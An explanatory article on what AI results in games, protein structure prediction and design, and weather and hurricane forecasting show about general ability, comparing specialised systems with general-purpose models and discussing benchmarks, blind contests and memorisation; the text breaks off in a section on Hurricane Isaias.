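# AI progress outside games, and what it shows about general ability

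## Games, specialised systems and general ones

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a sentence or reading a medical scan. Its most famous early successes came in games. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Since then AI has produced results in biology, weather forecasting, mathematics, language, medicine and other fields.

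How much those results show about general ability depends partly on the kind of system that produced them. A specialised system is built and trained for a single kind of problem. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many kinds of task, and today it is usually a large language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Specialised systems, most clearly game-playing programs, can be far better than any person at their own problem and useless at everything else.

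### Why researchers turned to games

According to *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016), pioneers of computing such as Alan Turing wrote game-playing programs to test whether a computer could do something that seemed to require intelligence. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) details the practical advantages of games. The rules are short and exact, and those of Go fit in a few lines. The score measures skill in weak players as well as strong ones, so even a small improvement shows up. Practice also takes little computing time. In one second, a computer of the time could run a couple of hundred games of *Super Mario Bros* or millions of games of a simple board game.

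Games also have ranked human players, whose performance provides a baseline for judging a system's results. Games have no fixed top score. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Game Arena* that play gets harder as the opponents get better, whereas a fixed list of questions stops separating good systems from very good ones once they all answer nearly every question correctly.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997, relied mainly on calculation. *Deep Blue*, a paper by its builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), describes 480 purpose-built chips that together examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. Part of each chip was an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, laid out like a chessboard, that generated legal moves. The machine evaluated positions using about 8,000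 features, including ones for king safety and pawn structure. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version in 1996, and the team spent most of the time before the rematch redesigning and tuning this evaluation, with a grandmaster as consultant.

People disagree about what this work contributed outside chess. IBM's own history of the project, *Deep Blue*, credits the underlying technology with advances in drug discovery and financial modelling. Schaul and colleagues recall the old argument that serious progress in chess would yield techniques for real-world problems, and conclude "well, no". Both can be right, because IBM's examples mostly concern ways of making many processors work together, and the chess knowledge was not applied elsewhere.

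The same approach had not worked as well for Go, which has about 10^170 possible positions. Go programs had stayed at strong amateur level for years, and experts expected to wait at least another decade for grandmaster-level play, as Plaat (2026) recounts in *Learning to Play*. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), explains in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. It had to learn how to judge a position without a list of 8,000 features written by people.

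### How the systems learn

AlphaGo judged positions using a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network takes in numbers that represent, say, a board position and outputs other numbers, such as an estimate of who is winning. Training adjusts the parameters, usually in a great many small steps, to improve the outputs. In supervised learning, the network trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the system learns from a reward signal instead of labelled answers. It takes actions, often in a simulated environment, and the signal measures how well they turned out.

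AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows the procedure in a clean form, because it used no human games at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a network with random parameters. For any position the network returns a probability for each possible move, **p**, and a forecast of the result, *v*, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program uses both to guide a search through possible continuations, and the search produces a better-considered set of move probabilities, **π**. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules give the actual result, *z*. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to make the following quantity smaller:

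*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalises bad forecasts of the result. The logarithm term penalises the network for rating moves differently from the search, and the last term discourages extreme parameter values. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to train on, so the program improves without a teacher.

AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program in the same tradition as Deep Blue. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. In other 100-game matches, it won 90 games of shogi (Japanese chess) against the champion program Elmo and 60 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program.

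A language model is also a neural network, but it is trained on text. It learns to predict what is missing. Given "the ship sailed into the", it should assign a high probability to "harbour" and a low one to "sandwich". Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answer. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 report by a Stanford-based study panel, explains that this seemed a promising route to broader systems because a trained model could do well on many difficult tasks, either immediately or after fine-tuning, a small amount of further training on a particular task. Research on games and research on language models have since merged to some extent. Hassabis notes that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, use some of the techniques that DeepMind developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

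An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models an hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. They had tools to compile their code, play practice games and read records of those games. A model could therefore work out why its program had lost, revise it and try again.

### What other fields share with games

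In his 2024 Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis listed three things that make a problem suitable for the kind of AI DeepMind builds: an enormous space of possible solutions to search, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Games have all three, while other fields have some of them, to very uneven degrees.

Success is harder to measure in conversation than in mathematics or weather forecasting. A proof is right or wrong, and a forecast can be checked against the actual weather a few days later. Schaul and colleagues, comparing games with the other standard test problems of 2011, found no natural score in either language or physical robotics. AI systems have changed greatly since then, but somebody still has to decide what makes a good summary or a good lesson. AI100 observes that people usually have to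 define the reward signals for real-world problems by hand, separately for each kind of task. Even some games lack a clear measure of success. *Minecraft*, in which players explore and build as they please, sets no particular goal, and *Games for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023) recommends it as a testing ground for that reason.

The greatest advantage games have over other fields is that they can be simulated accurately. For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a program for an online strategy game entirely inside their own copy of the game. They checked the copy by replaying 10,000 recorded games through it, and every result matched that of the game's own engine. No simulation of a living cell or a hospital ward could pass a test like that, so a system that practises in one may learn things that are false outside it.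 Self-play also needs an opponent, which a protein, for example, cannot be. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes that the technique works only where competition between two players generates the data that the system needs.

Where there is no good simulator, a system may be able to learn from data instead. DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold started from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades. Text is plentiful, but records of what a robot's hand senses when it picks up an egg are scarce. Real decisions also differ from chess in that they rarely rest on complete information. Kelly (2026) gives this reason in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* for adding poker and the bluffing game Werewolf to Google's public contest between language models.

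In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation, Hassabis and Manyika (2026) say that DeepMind applies much the same conditions when it chooses what to work on. If developers pick problems because they resemble games, then success on those problems is good evidence that the methods work on game-like problems outside games, but much weaker evidence about problems that nobody picked.

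### Three meanings of "general"

People who call an AI system general may mean any of three things, and arguments about AI progress often slide from one to another.

People who call AI "general" may mean a *general method*, a recipe for building systems that works in many fields if someone retrains the system for each one. They may instead mean a *many-task system*, a single trained system that performs many different tasks without retraining. Or they may mean a *quick learner*, a system that soon picks up tasks unlike those it was trained on. This last meaning is the closest to the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

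AlphaZero is a general method for producing specialised game players. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network design and settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the number of legal moves. A team of engineers would have had to start again to make Deep Blue play another game. But DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so no single copy played all three. AI100 drew the same distinction for the AlphaGo line of programs as a whole, saying that the method of producing the Go player was general but the player itself was not.

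AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but that figure understates how much practice it needed. DeepMind had 5,000 specialised processors generating matches in parallel, and the full training for each game ran to 700,000 steps of 4,096 examples, or nearly 2.9 billion examples counting repeats. Each copy also began from random parameters, so the shogi player gained nothing from the chess player's experience, although the two games are related. A person who knows chess can learn to play shogi at a beginner's level in an afternoon and then improve with practice.

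Language models, by contrast, can do many tasks but have been much weaker than specialised systems in any one game. In Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had leading models of February 2026 play chess, heads-up poker and Werewolf with no fine-tuning and no tools. In chess, a model received the position and the earlier moves as text and had to name a legal move itself; after four failed attempts it lost the game. The same models played all three games, which no chess engine could do. However, language models have played chess far below engine level. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at 758 on its low-effort setting, roughly a beginner's rating. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the chess engine Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652. The ratings come from different pools, so the exact gap means little, but Stockfish is clearly much stronger.

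Later models are stronger, but the gap had still not closed everywhere by October 2026. That month, McPheeters (2026) reported in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* that StarCraft programs written by the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of their games against the top three human-written programs. The model had only an hour for each program.

Doing many tasks does not make a system a quick learner either. Game Arena's designers argue, rightly it seems, that games are too complex for a model to win by rote memory. But language models were trained on a great deal of text about chess and poker, so competent play may draw on long preparation. A fair test of quick learning needs tasks that the system cannot have prepared for. Schaul and colleagues sketched a test in which a computer draws new games at random from a language for describing games and gives the system a fixed amount of time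 with each. The system practises for as much of that time as it likes, then declares itself ready, and only the games it plays after that count. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis lists learning a new game among the things that language models could not do. His remark predates the models of late 2026, and controlled experiments would be a better guide.

Much of the scientific work that followed AlphaGo supports the claim of a general method. Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" but traces several of them back to ideas from AlphaGo. Evidence for the other two meanings has to come mainly from general-purpose models and from studies across fields. These studies use statistics to check whether scores on different tests rise together, and experiments to check whether training on one task helps with another. The type of system and the kind of evidence vary by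 field, as follows.

| Field | Type of system | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Specialised | Blind prediction contests, in which entrants submit before anyone publishes the answers |
| Weather | Mostly specialised | Forecasts checked against what happened |
| Mathematics | Both | Proofs and answers that a person or a computer can check |
| Software, cryptography and physics | Mostly general-purpose models, often as agents | Programs that run, attacks that work, calculations with a known answer |
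| Language, vision and hearing | Both, with general-purpose models now dominant in language | Benchmarks: fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule |
| Cells, materials and drugs | Mostly specialised | Laboratory tests, and re-analyses by other researchers |
| Medicine, teaching and paid work | Both | Trials with people, and records from everyday use |
| Driving and robots | Mostly specialised | Road records and physical trials |

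## Protein structure: blind prediction contests

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. A protein is a chain of amino acids, smaller molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, cheaply from a gene, but measuring the shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. A program that could predict the shape from the sequence would save a lot of work.

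Predicting a protein's finished shape is a different task from explaining how the chain folds into it. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, provides a "parts list". A program can use it to predict the shape without modeling the folding process. People who say that an AI system "folds" a protein nearly always mean that it predicts the finished shape.

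### The contest and its scores

Researchers began simulating protein folding on computers in the 1970s, but for a long time their progress was hard to judge. A group could test its program on known structures, adjust the program until it did well, and publish the best cases. In the 1990s researchers at Johns Hopkins University claimed to have largely solved the problem, decades before it was largely solved.

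The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind prediction contest that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Entrants see only the sequence and may submit up to five models of each structure. Automatic servers usually have about three days to answer, and teams with human experts have about three weeks. Independent assessors then compare the models with the measured structures.

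The best-known score for a single chain is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and count how many amino acids land close to their true positions:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A model with 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its amino acids within the four distances scores 67.5. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi's rule of thumb is that random models score around 20, models with a roughly correct overall arrangement about 50, and accurate models about 70. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, has treated scores of around 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement.

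### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, the version DeepMind entered in 2020, starts by searching databases for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other species. It lines them up in a table with one row per relative and one column per position in the chain. This table contains indirect evidence about shape. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often survives only when a matching mutation occurs at the other, so the two columns tend to change together. The program can also use up to four templates, which are measured structures of related proteins.

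The network keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, which holds its current estimate of how the two relate in space. It passes both tables through 48 blocks of processing. The central operation is attention, the same one that language models use to relate the words of a sentence. For each position *i*, the network calculates how much weight to give every other position *j*:

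*a*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d* + *b*ᵢⱼ)

Here **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the network computes from the two positions. Their product is large when *j* has information relevant to *i*. The term *b*ᵢⱼ comes from the table of pairs, so an early guess that two positions are close makes the network compare them more. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the network then updates position *i* with a weighted average of information from the others.

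Information also flows the other way, from the aligned sequences into the table of pairs. A further step updates each pair of positions using a third position. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, and this step helps the network keep its estimates consistent.

The last part of the network produces coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle that can move and turn freely. All the triangles start in the same place, and the network shifts them over eight rounds until they form a chain. It also sets the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. The program feeds the result back through the network several times and gives each position a confidence score.

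AlphaFold 2's result in 2020 was far better than any before it. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest class, proteins for which entrants could find no useful template. The best median on that class had been about 59 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold won. Hundreds of scientists followed the December 2020 meeting online, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024).

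AlphaFold 2 is a specialised system, in one respect more so than AlphaZero. AlphaZero needed little more than the rules of each game, whereas the designers of AlphaFold 2 built in facts about evolution and geometry, such as that the distances among three points must be consistent. Attention and training on examples are general methods, but the network as a whole is useful only for molecules.

### AlphaFold 3, its rivals and CASP17

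Most proteins work with other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins combined with DNA, RNA, metal ions and ligands (small molecules that bind to proteins, including most drugs). It relies less on aligned sequences than AlphaFold 2 did. It also replaces the moving triangles with diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. The program starts with atoms at random positions and removes the randomness step by step. Different random starts give different structures, so the program must also rank the results.

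Another line of work starts from protein language models, which learn to predict amino acids much as text models learn to predict words. Biohub, a biomedical institute in California, released one called ESMFold2 in May 2026. Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering, describes it as a sequence model trained on 2.8 billion sequences, with an added part that predicts structure. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that Biohub used the model to predict 1.1 billion structures. Biohub says the model beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting complexes of several proteins, including antibodies attached to their targets. Sergey Ovchinnikov of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found this impressive but not very surprising, since Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun off from DeepMind, had made large gains on such structures with a private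 model earlier in the year.

By CASP17, whose results came out in Rome in November 2026, a winning team could gain by combining such programs. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes EnsembleFold, an entry from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. EnsembleFold runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best of the candidate structures they produce. The team came first for single chains, on both the combined score and overall accuracy. It also came first at predicting protein complexes, immune complexes, and the number of copies of each chain in a complex.

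Xinhua got these rankings from the supercomputing centre, a member of the winning team, and they give places, not scores. They are good evidence that the team's whole approach worked. It is harder to say how much of the advantage came from combining engines, because the team also added evolutionary data and had a very large supercomputer. EnsembleFold also ranked first at estimating the accuracy of models of protein complexes. This suggests that combining engines may have contributed, because running several engines only helps if the team can tell which one got the answer right.

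### Blind targets with familiar relatives

A blind contest prevents several common ways that researchers fool themselves. The target's structure is unpublished, so it cannot be in the training data. Entrants cannot choose favorable cases, tune a program until it reproduces the known answer, or pick a scoring rule afterwards. Few tests of AI are this well controlled, and leaks between training and test data have inflated published results in several other sciences.

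A protein whose structure is unpublished may still closely resemble published ones. Proteins often keep similar shapes as they evolve, so a new target often has a relative in the Protein Data Bank, and a system could do well by recalling that relative's structure and adjusting it. CASP's organisers grade targets by how much such relatives help with prediction. AlphaFold 2's score of 87.0 on the hardest class was so persuasive because the system could not have copied whole structures for those targets, though it could still have assembled familiar pieces. Finding out how far its knowledge extends requires tests that deliberately vary how closely targets resemble known proteins.

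One such test uses fold-switching proteins, which can take on two different shapes with the same sequence. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, by Lauren Porter and colleagues, tested whether AlphaFold could predict both shapes for 92 of these proteins. The team used several versions, including AlphaFold 3, and generated about 280,000 models. The programs produced both shapes for only 32 of the 92, although all were probably in the training data. They succeeded on one of seven fold-switchers outside the training data. Fold-switchers are unusual, so these results are weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary proteins, but they suggest that AlphaFold has not learned the underlying energies that would explain why a chain has two stable shapes. In Chemistry World, Brenda Rubenstein of Brown University welcomed the study's rigour but said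 she "wouldn't bet too staunchly against machine learning models in general", noting that her own team had used the programs successfully on difficult structures.

Tests on drug-like molecules give a similar result, which matters more in practice because drug companies are most interested in molecules that nobody has tried. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar and colleagues tested four programs, including AlphaFold 3, on 2,600 measured structures of proteins with bound ligands. All the structures were released after the programs' training cutoff, which made the test nearly as clean as a blind one. The programs did well on structures that closely resembled something in the training data and much worse as the resemblance fell. The researchers concluded that the programs were largely memorising how ligands sit in protein pockets.

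In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters and colleagues (2025) altered known proteins so that the ligand should no longer bind. One version replaced every amino acid in the binding pocket with glycine, the smallest, which removes nearly everything the ligand holds on to. Another filled the pocket with a bulky amino acid. The programs still tended to put the ligand in its usual place, sometimes with atoms overlapping, whereas a program that had learned the chemistry would have moved it.

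ESMFold, the predecessor of ESMFold2, appears to calculate a protein's structure in stages rather than look it up. In about 2,000 experiments, researchers copied the model's internal values for a protein with a hairpin bend into its processing of a protein made of helices, and found where in the network this made a hairpin appear in the output. Early layers carried chemical features such as electric charge from the sequence into the table of pairs, and later layers built up distances. The calculation may still be reliable only for proteins similar to those the model was trained on. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University told Callaway and Naddaf that his biggest question about ESMFold2 was how well it does on proteins very different from known ones, because the first version had not been especially good at them.

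### Can general-purpose models fold proteins?

In late 2026 many people began to argue that general-purpose models were overtaking specialised ones like AlphaFold. The results behind this claim cover running specialised programs, designing new proteins, and predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, but CASP measures only the last of these.

Anthropic's August 2026 result was mainly of the first kind. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how the company's Claude models designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. In one set-up, Claude had 48 hours and up to 12,500 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, which it used to run specialised design and folding programs. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, reports that Claude produced working binders against 14 of 15 targets and that roughly 22–35% of its designs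 succeeded. He is impressed, but credits Claude with coordinating tools that protein designers use every day.

Claude also had instructions from experts. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, explains that Anthropic wrote the working knowledge of a design campaign into a single prompt, but did not specify where on any target to bind or what sequence to use. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, draws on an analysis by the biochemist Brandon Frenz to explain why Claude did better than human designers with the same tools. He attributes the difference to Anthropic's instruction to score designs with ESMFold2, which few people were yet using. On this account, much of the credit belongs to a specialised system. Claude's ability to run a long technical project is still notable, but it is different from knowing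 how proteins fold.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI made a stronger claim in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reporting that its models could design protein structures and sequences with reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test, as ifeng's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) explains. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound their target. More than half of those 35 were for a single target, the immune protein IL-17A. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported a 19% success rate, but the comparison is loose because the experiments differed.

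The models had a higher success rate in a second experiment, which set an easier task. They rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies that already worked, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. On a computer test of designing a protein around a fixed piece of structure, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on designing three-dimensional shapes.

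OpenAI's results on folding itself were much less impressive. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release, lists predicting a whole structure from its sequence among the models' weak points. It adds that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks. That caution matters for results such as those on docking, which means placing a small molecule in a protein's pocket. GPT-6.2 scored 93% on docking, while the specialised program DiffDock-L scored 50%. Specialised programs have also relied on remembered cases most visibly in docking.

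There is less published evidence on structure prediction for Anthropic. TecStudio's *Anthropic lança Mythos 5.2, versão avançada do Fable que supera AlphaFold2* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 model beat AlphaFold 2 at modelling viral capsids, the protein shells of viruses. AlphaFold 2 is a weak baseline here because it was six years old by then and was trained on single protein chains, while a capsid consists of many copies of one or a few proteins.

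### Folding with and without databases

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) directly tested 12 coding agents in December 2026 on targets from CASP16, the 2024 contest. The agents were built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent received a sequence and had to produce the positions of all the atoms within a fixed time. It could write and run code but could not use any other neural network, including AlphaFold. The agents could search databases of sequences and measured structures in the open-book version but not in the closed-book version.

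Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 when it had the databases and 24.1 when it did not. By AlQuraishi's rule of thumb, the first score means that the overall arrangement is often about right, and the second is barely better than a random model. With databases, the agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 on targets that had a close structural template, but on targets where a template search found nothing, their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's.

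A competent user of an old technique would produce this pattern. The technique finds a relative of known structure and fits the new sequence onto it. This takes skill, since the agent has to write the software in limited time, but it doesn't require much ability to infer a shape from the sequence alone. The CASP16 structures were two years old, so this was not a blind test, and a model could in principle have seen the answers in training. However, the closed-book scores suggest that the agents could not reproduce the answers from memory to any useful degree.

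The agents also had trouble choosing between their own models. Zheng and colleagues tested whether physical energy calculations, from the long-established software Rosetta and from a traditional force field, could pick the better of two attempts by the same agent in one session. The calculations did hardly better than chance. EnsembleFold's method depends on this step, and an agent gains little from trying again if it has no reliable way to judge its own models.

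Zheng and colleagues nevertheless concluded that "we have totally underestimated the power of coding agents on protein folding". That is defensible if compared with what anyone expected of a chatbot. In early December, Jonathan Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* mentioned another outside benchmark, in which current models under the conditions of the early CASP contests beat the best automatic methods of that time. But the agents are far behind the specialised systems of 2026 when they have nothing similar to look up.

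### Recall, reasoning and training on sequences

Ouyang's own test addressed memory more directly. Some months earlier he had gained access to Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's programme for life scientists, and he tested whether it could fold proteins as a human expert could. He used stricter controls than the published demonstrations and monitored the model's written reasoning for signs that it was recalling a known protein. He concluded, in the title of his post, that the models fold by recall. A model may use recall that its written reasoning doesn't show, so the test could miss some cases, but this flaw would not produce false ones. A bigger limitation is that Mythos 5.1 was no longer the latest version when he published.

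The newer models had probably seen more protein data. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins. These came from 167 families with no solved structure and at most three papers each, so the models could hardly have read about them. Each model had to continue the chain, and Tu scored the first amino acid it wrote. Tu repeated the test on shuffled copies, which contain the same amino acids in random order, to find out how much of the accuracy depended on the actual sequence.

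Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% of the time on shuffled ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 34.9% and 7.5% of the time. For the GPT, Gemini and open-weight models, the gap between real and shuffled proteins was never more than 3 percentage points. The Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as a system trained on sequence databases would. Fable 5.2 beat every open protein language model that Tu ran on this test, including those trained only on sequences.

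Tu's results complicate the "recall" explanation. In a follow-up, the latest Claude models could also predict the next amino acid in 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. None of these proteins had an earlier relative sharing half or more of its sequence. The models cannot have memorised them, and seem instead to have learned regularities that hold across many proteins, much as specialised models do. But predicting the next amino acid is very different from predicting a structure, and the same Fable 5.2 scored 24.1 in the closed-book folding test.

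The GPT-6 models are puzzling because they can design shapes that bind, yet they show almost no knowledge of sequences on Tu's test. They may be relying on what people have written about proteins and on geometry worked out in code, with specialised models filling in the sequences. Anthropic trained Claude on proteins, which is the most likely source of its new ability. A general-purpose model that gains a field in this way can do a wider range of tasks, but it has not shown that it learns quickly, because the specialised models needed the same kind of data in similarly large amounts.

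## Weather: forecasts checked against what happened

Weather forecasters make predictions several times a day, before anyone knows the outcome, and can check them within days. National weather services have scored their forecasts for decades. AI models now run alongside the older methods, so meteorologists can compare the two on the same storms and heatwaves.

### Equations and learned patterns

A modern forecast starts from an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and moisture at points on a three-dimensional grid around the Earth. A physics-based model then solves the equations for how air moves and carries heat and moisture, in short time steps. Wallace Hogsett, then at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that each such forecast needs an enormous supercomputer. HRES, the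 high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has grid points about 9 kilometres apart and divides the atmosphere into 137 levels.

A learned model has a neural network in place of the equations. Developers usually train it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The years from 1979 to 2017, which several models used, contain about 57,000 snapshots six hours apart. From a snapshot *x*ₜ the network *f* predicts the next one, and training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average squared error smaller:

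*L*(θ) = average of (*f*θ(*x*ₜ) − *x*ₜ₊₆ₕ)²

GraphCast, a DeepMind model, represents one snapshot of the world's weather with roughly 236 million numbers. To forecast ten days ahead, it predicts the weather six hours later and uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one, repeating this for 40 steps in total.

Running an AI forecast takes little computation because each step needs only one pass through the network, covers hours at once and works on a coarser grid than HRES. Training is the computationally intensive part, and it happens before anyone runs a forecast. A new forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor, according to Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*.

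AI weather models like DeepMind's contain no equations of motion. A Michigan Public story (2025) describes them as knowing nothing about physics, and in it James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, explains that they pick out subtle patterns in historical records instead. But they still depend on physics-based models, which helped to produce the data they learn from. Most also take their starting conditions from a physics-based system, so they would lose that input if a weather service switched the system off.

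Some models produce a single forecast, while others produce an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts used to estimate probabilities. If 16 of 64 forecasts show a storm making landfall in Florida, the estimated chance is 25%. A fast model helps because a large ensemble requires many runs. DeepMind's GenCast generates its forecasts by diffusion, the technique that AlphaFold 3 uses to place atoms.

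### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The NHC forecasts the position and maximum wind speed of each storm every six hours, for up to five days ahead. After the season its staff compare the forecasts with a careful reconstruction of the storm's path. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the true one. To allow for easy and difficult seasons, they also calculate skill:

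skill (%) = 100 × (*e*_b − *e*_f) / *e*_b

Here *e*_f is the forecast's average error and *e*_b is that of CLIPER5, a simple baseline that uses the storm's current motion and the behavior of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere.

DeepMind released a hurricane model in June 2025. The company trained it on global weather data and 45 years of tropical cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The NHC's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results for the 2025 season. The table shows average Atlantic track errors in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), with every method tested on the same forecasts.

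| Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| NHC official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| HCCA, a weighted combination of models | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| European physics-based model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| US physics-based model (GFS) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
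| CLIPER5 baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |

At three days, DeepMind's error was 18% lower than the official forecast's, equivalent to a skill of 77% against 72%. The advantage had disappeared by five days, although that comparison used only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind did best at long range, with a five-day error of 87.3 nautical miles against 111.9 for the official forecast. The US model was a weak baseline that season, so comparing DeepMind with it alone would have made DeepMind look about twice as accurate as its competition.

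NHC forecasters study all the available models before making the official forecast, and Hogsett says they began to use AI models as guidance during the 2025 season. DeepMind's model therefore beat people who could often consult its output. For tracks, the centre's own 2025 figures do not support Hogsett's claim that the official forecast is more skilful and more consistent than any single model, though they come closer to supporting it for wind speed.

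Google DeepMind said in *WeatherNext* (August 2026) that its cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning. Figures from the National Hurricane Center (NHC) support this in some comparisons. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the European physics-based model's two-day forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, its four-day forecasts nearly matched the official three-day ones. But compared with the official forecast in the Atlantic, DeepMind gained only about nine hours at three days and had no gain at five days.

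DeepMind's lead continued in 2026. By September 6, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than those of the official NHC forecast, according to Franklin's figures, which Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. On wind speed, DeepMind did only about as well as the NHC, and HCCA did best.

DeepMind's forecasts also change more from one run to the next, which a table of average errors doesn't show. During Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track errors were well below everyone else's, but its early forecasts jumped erratically between runs. The NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy to avoid such jumps, because officials deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a stable forecast.

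### Hurricane Isaias and the other AI models

Hurricane Isaias hit Destin, Florida, on October 9, 2026, as a Category 2 storm. The physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore farther west, near Louisiana or Mississippi. The AI models had favoured a stronger, faster one heading for Alabama or the Florida panhandle.

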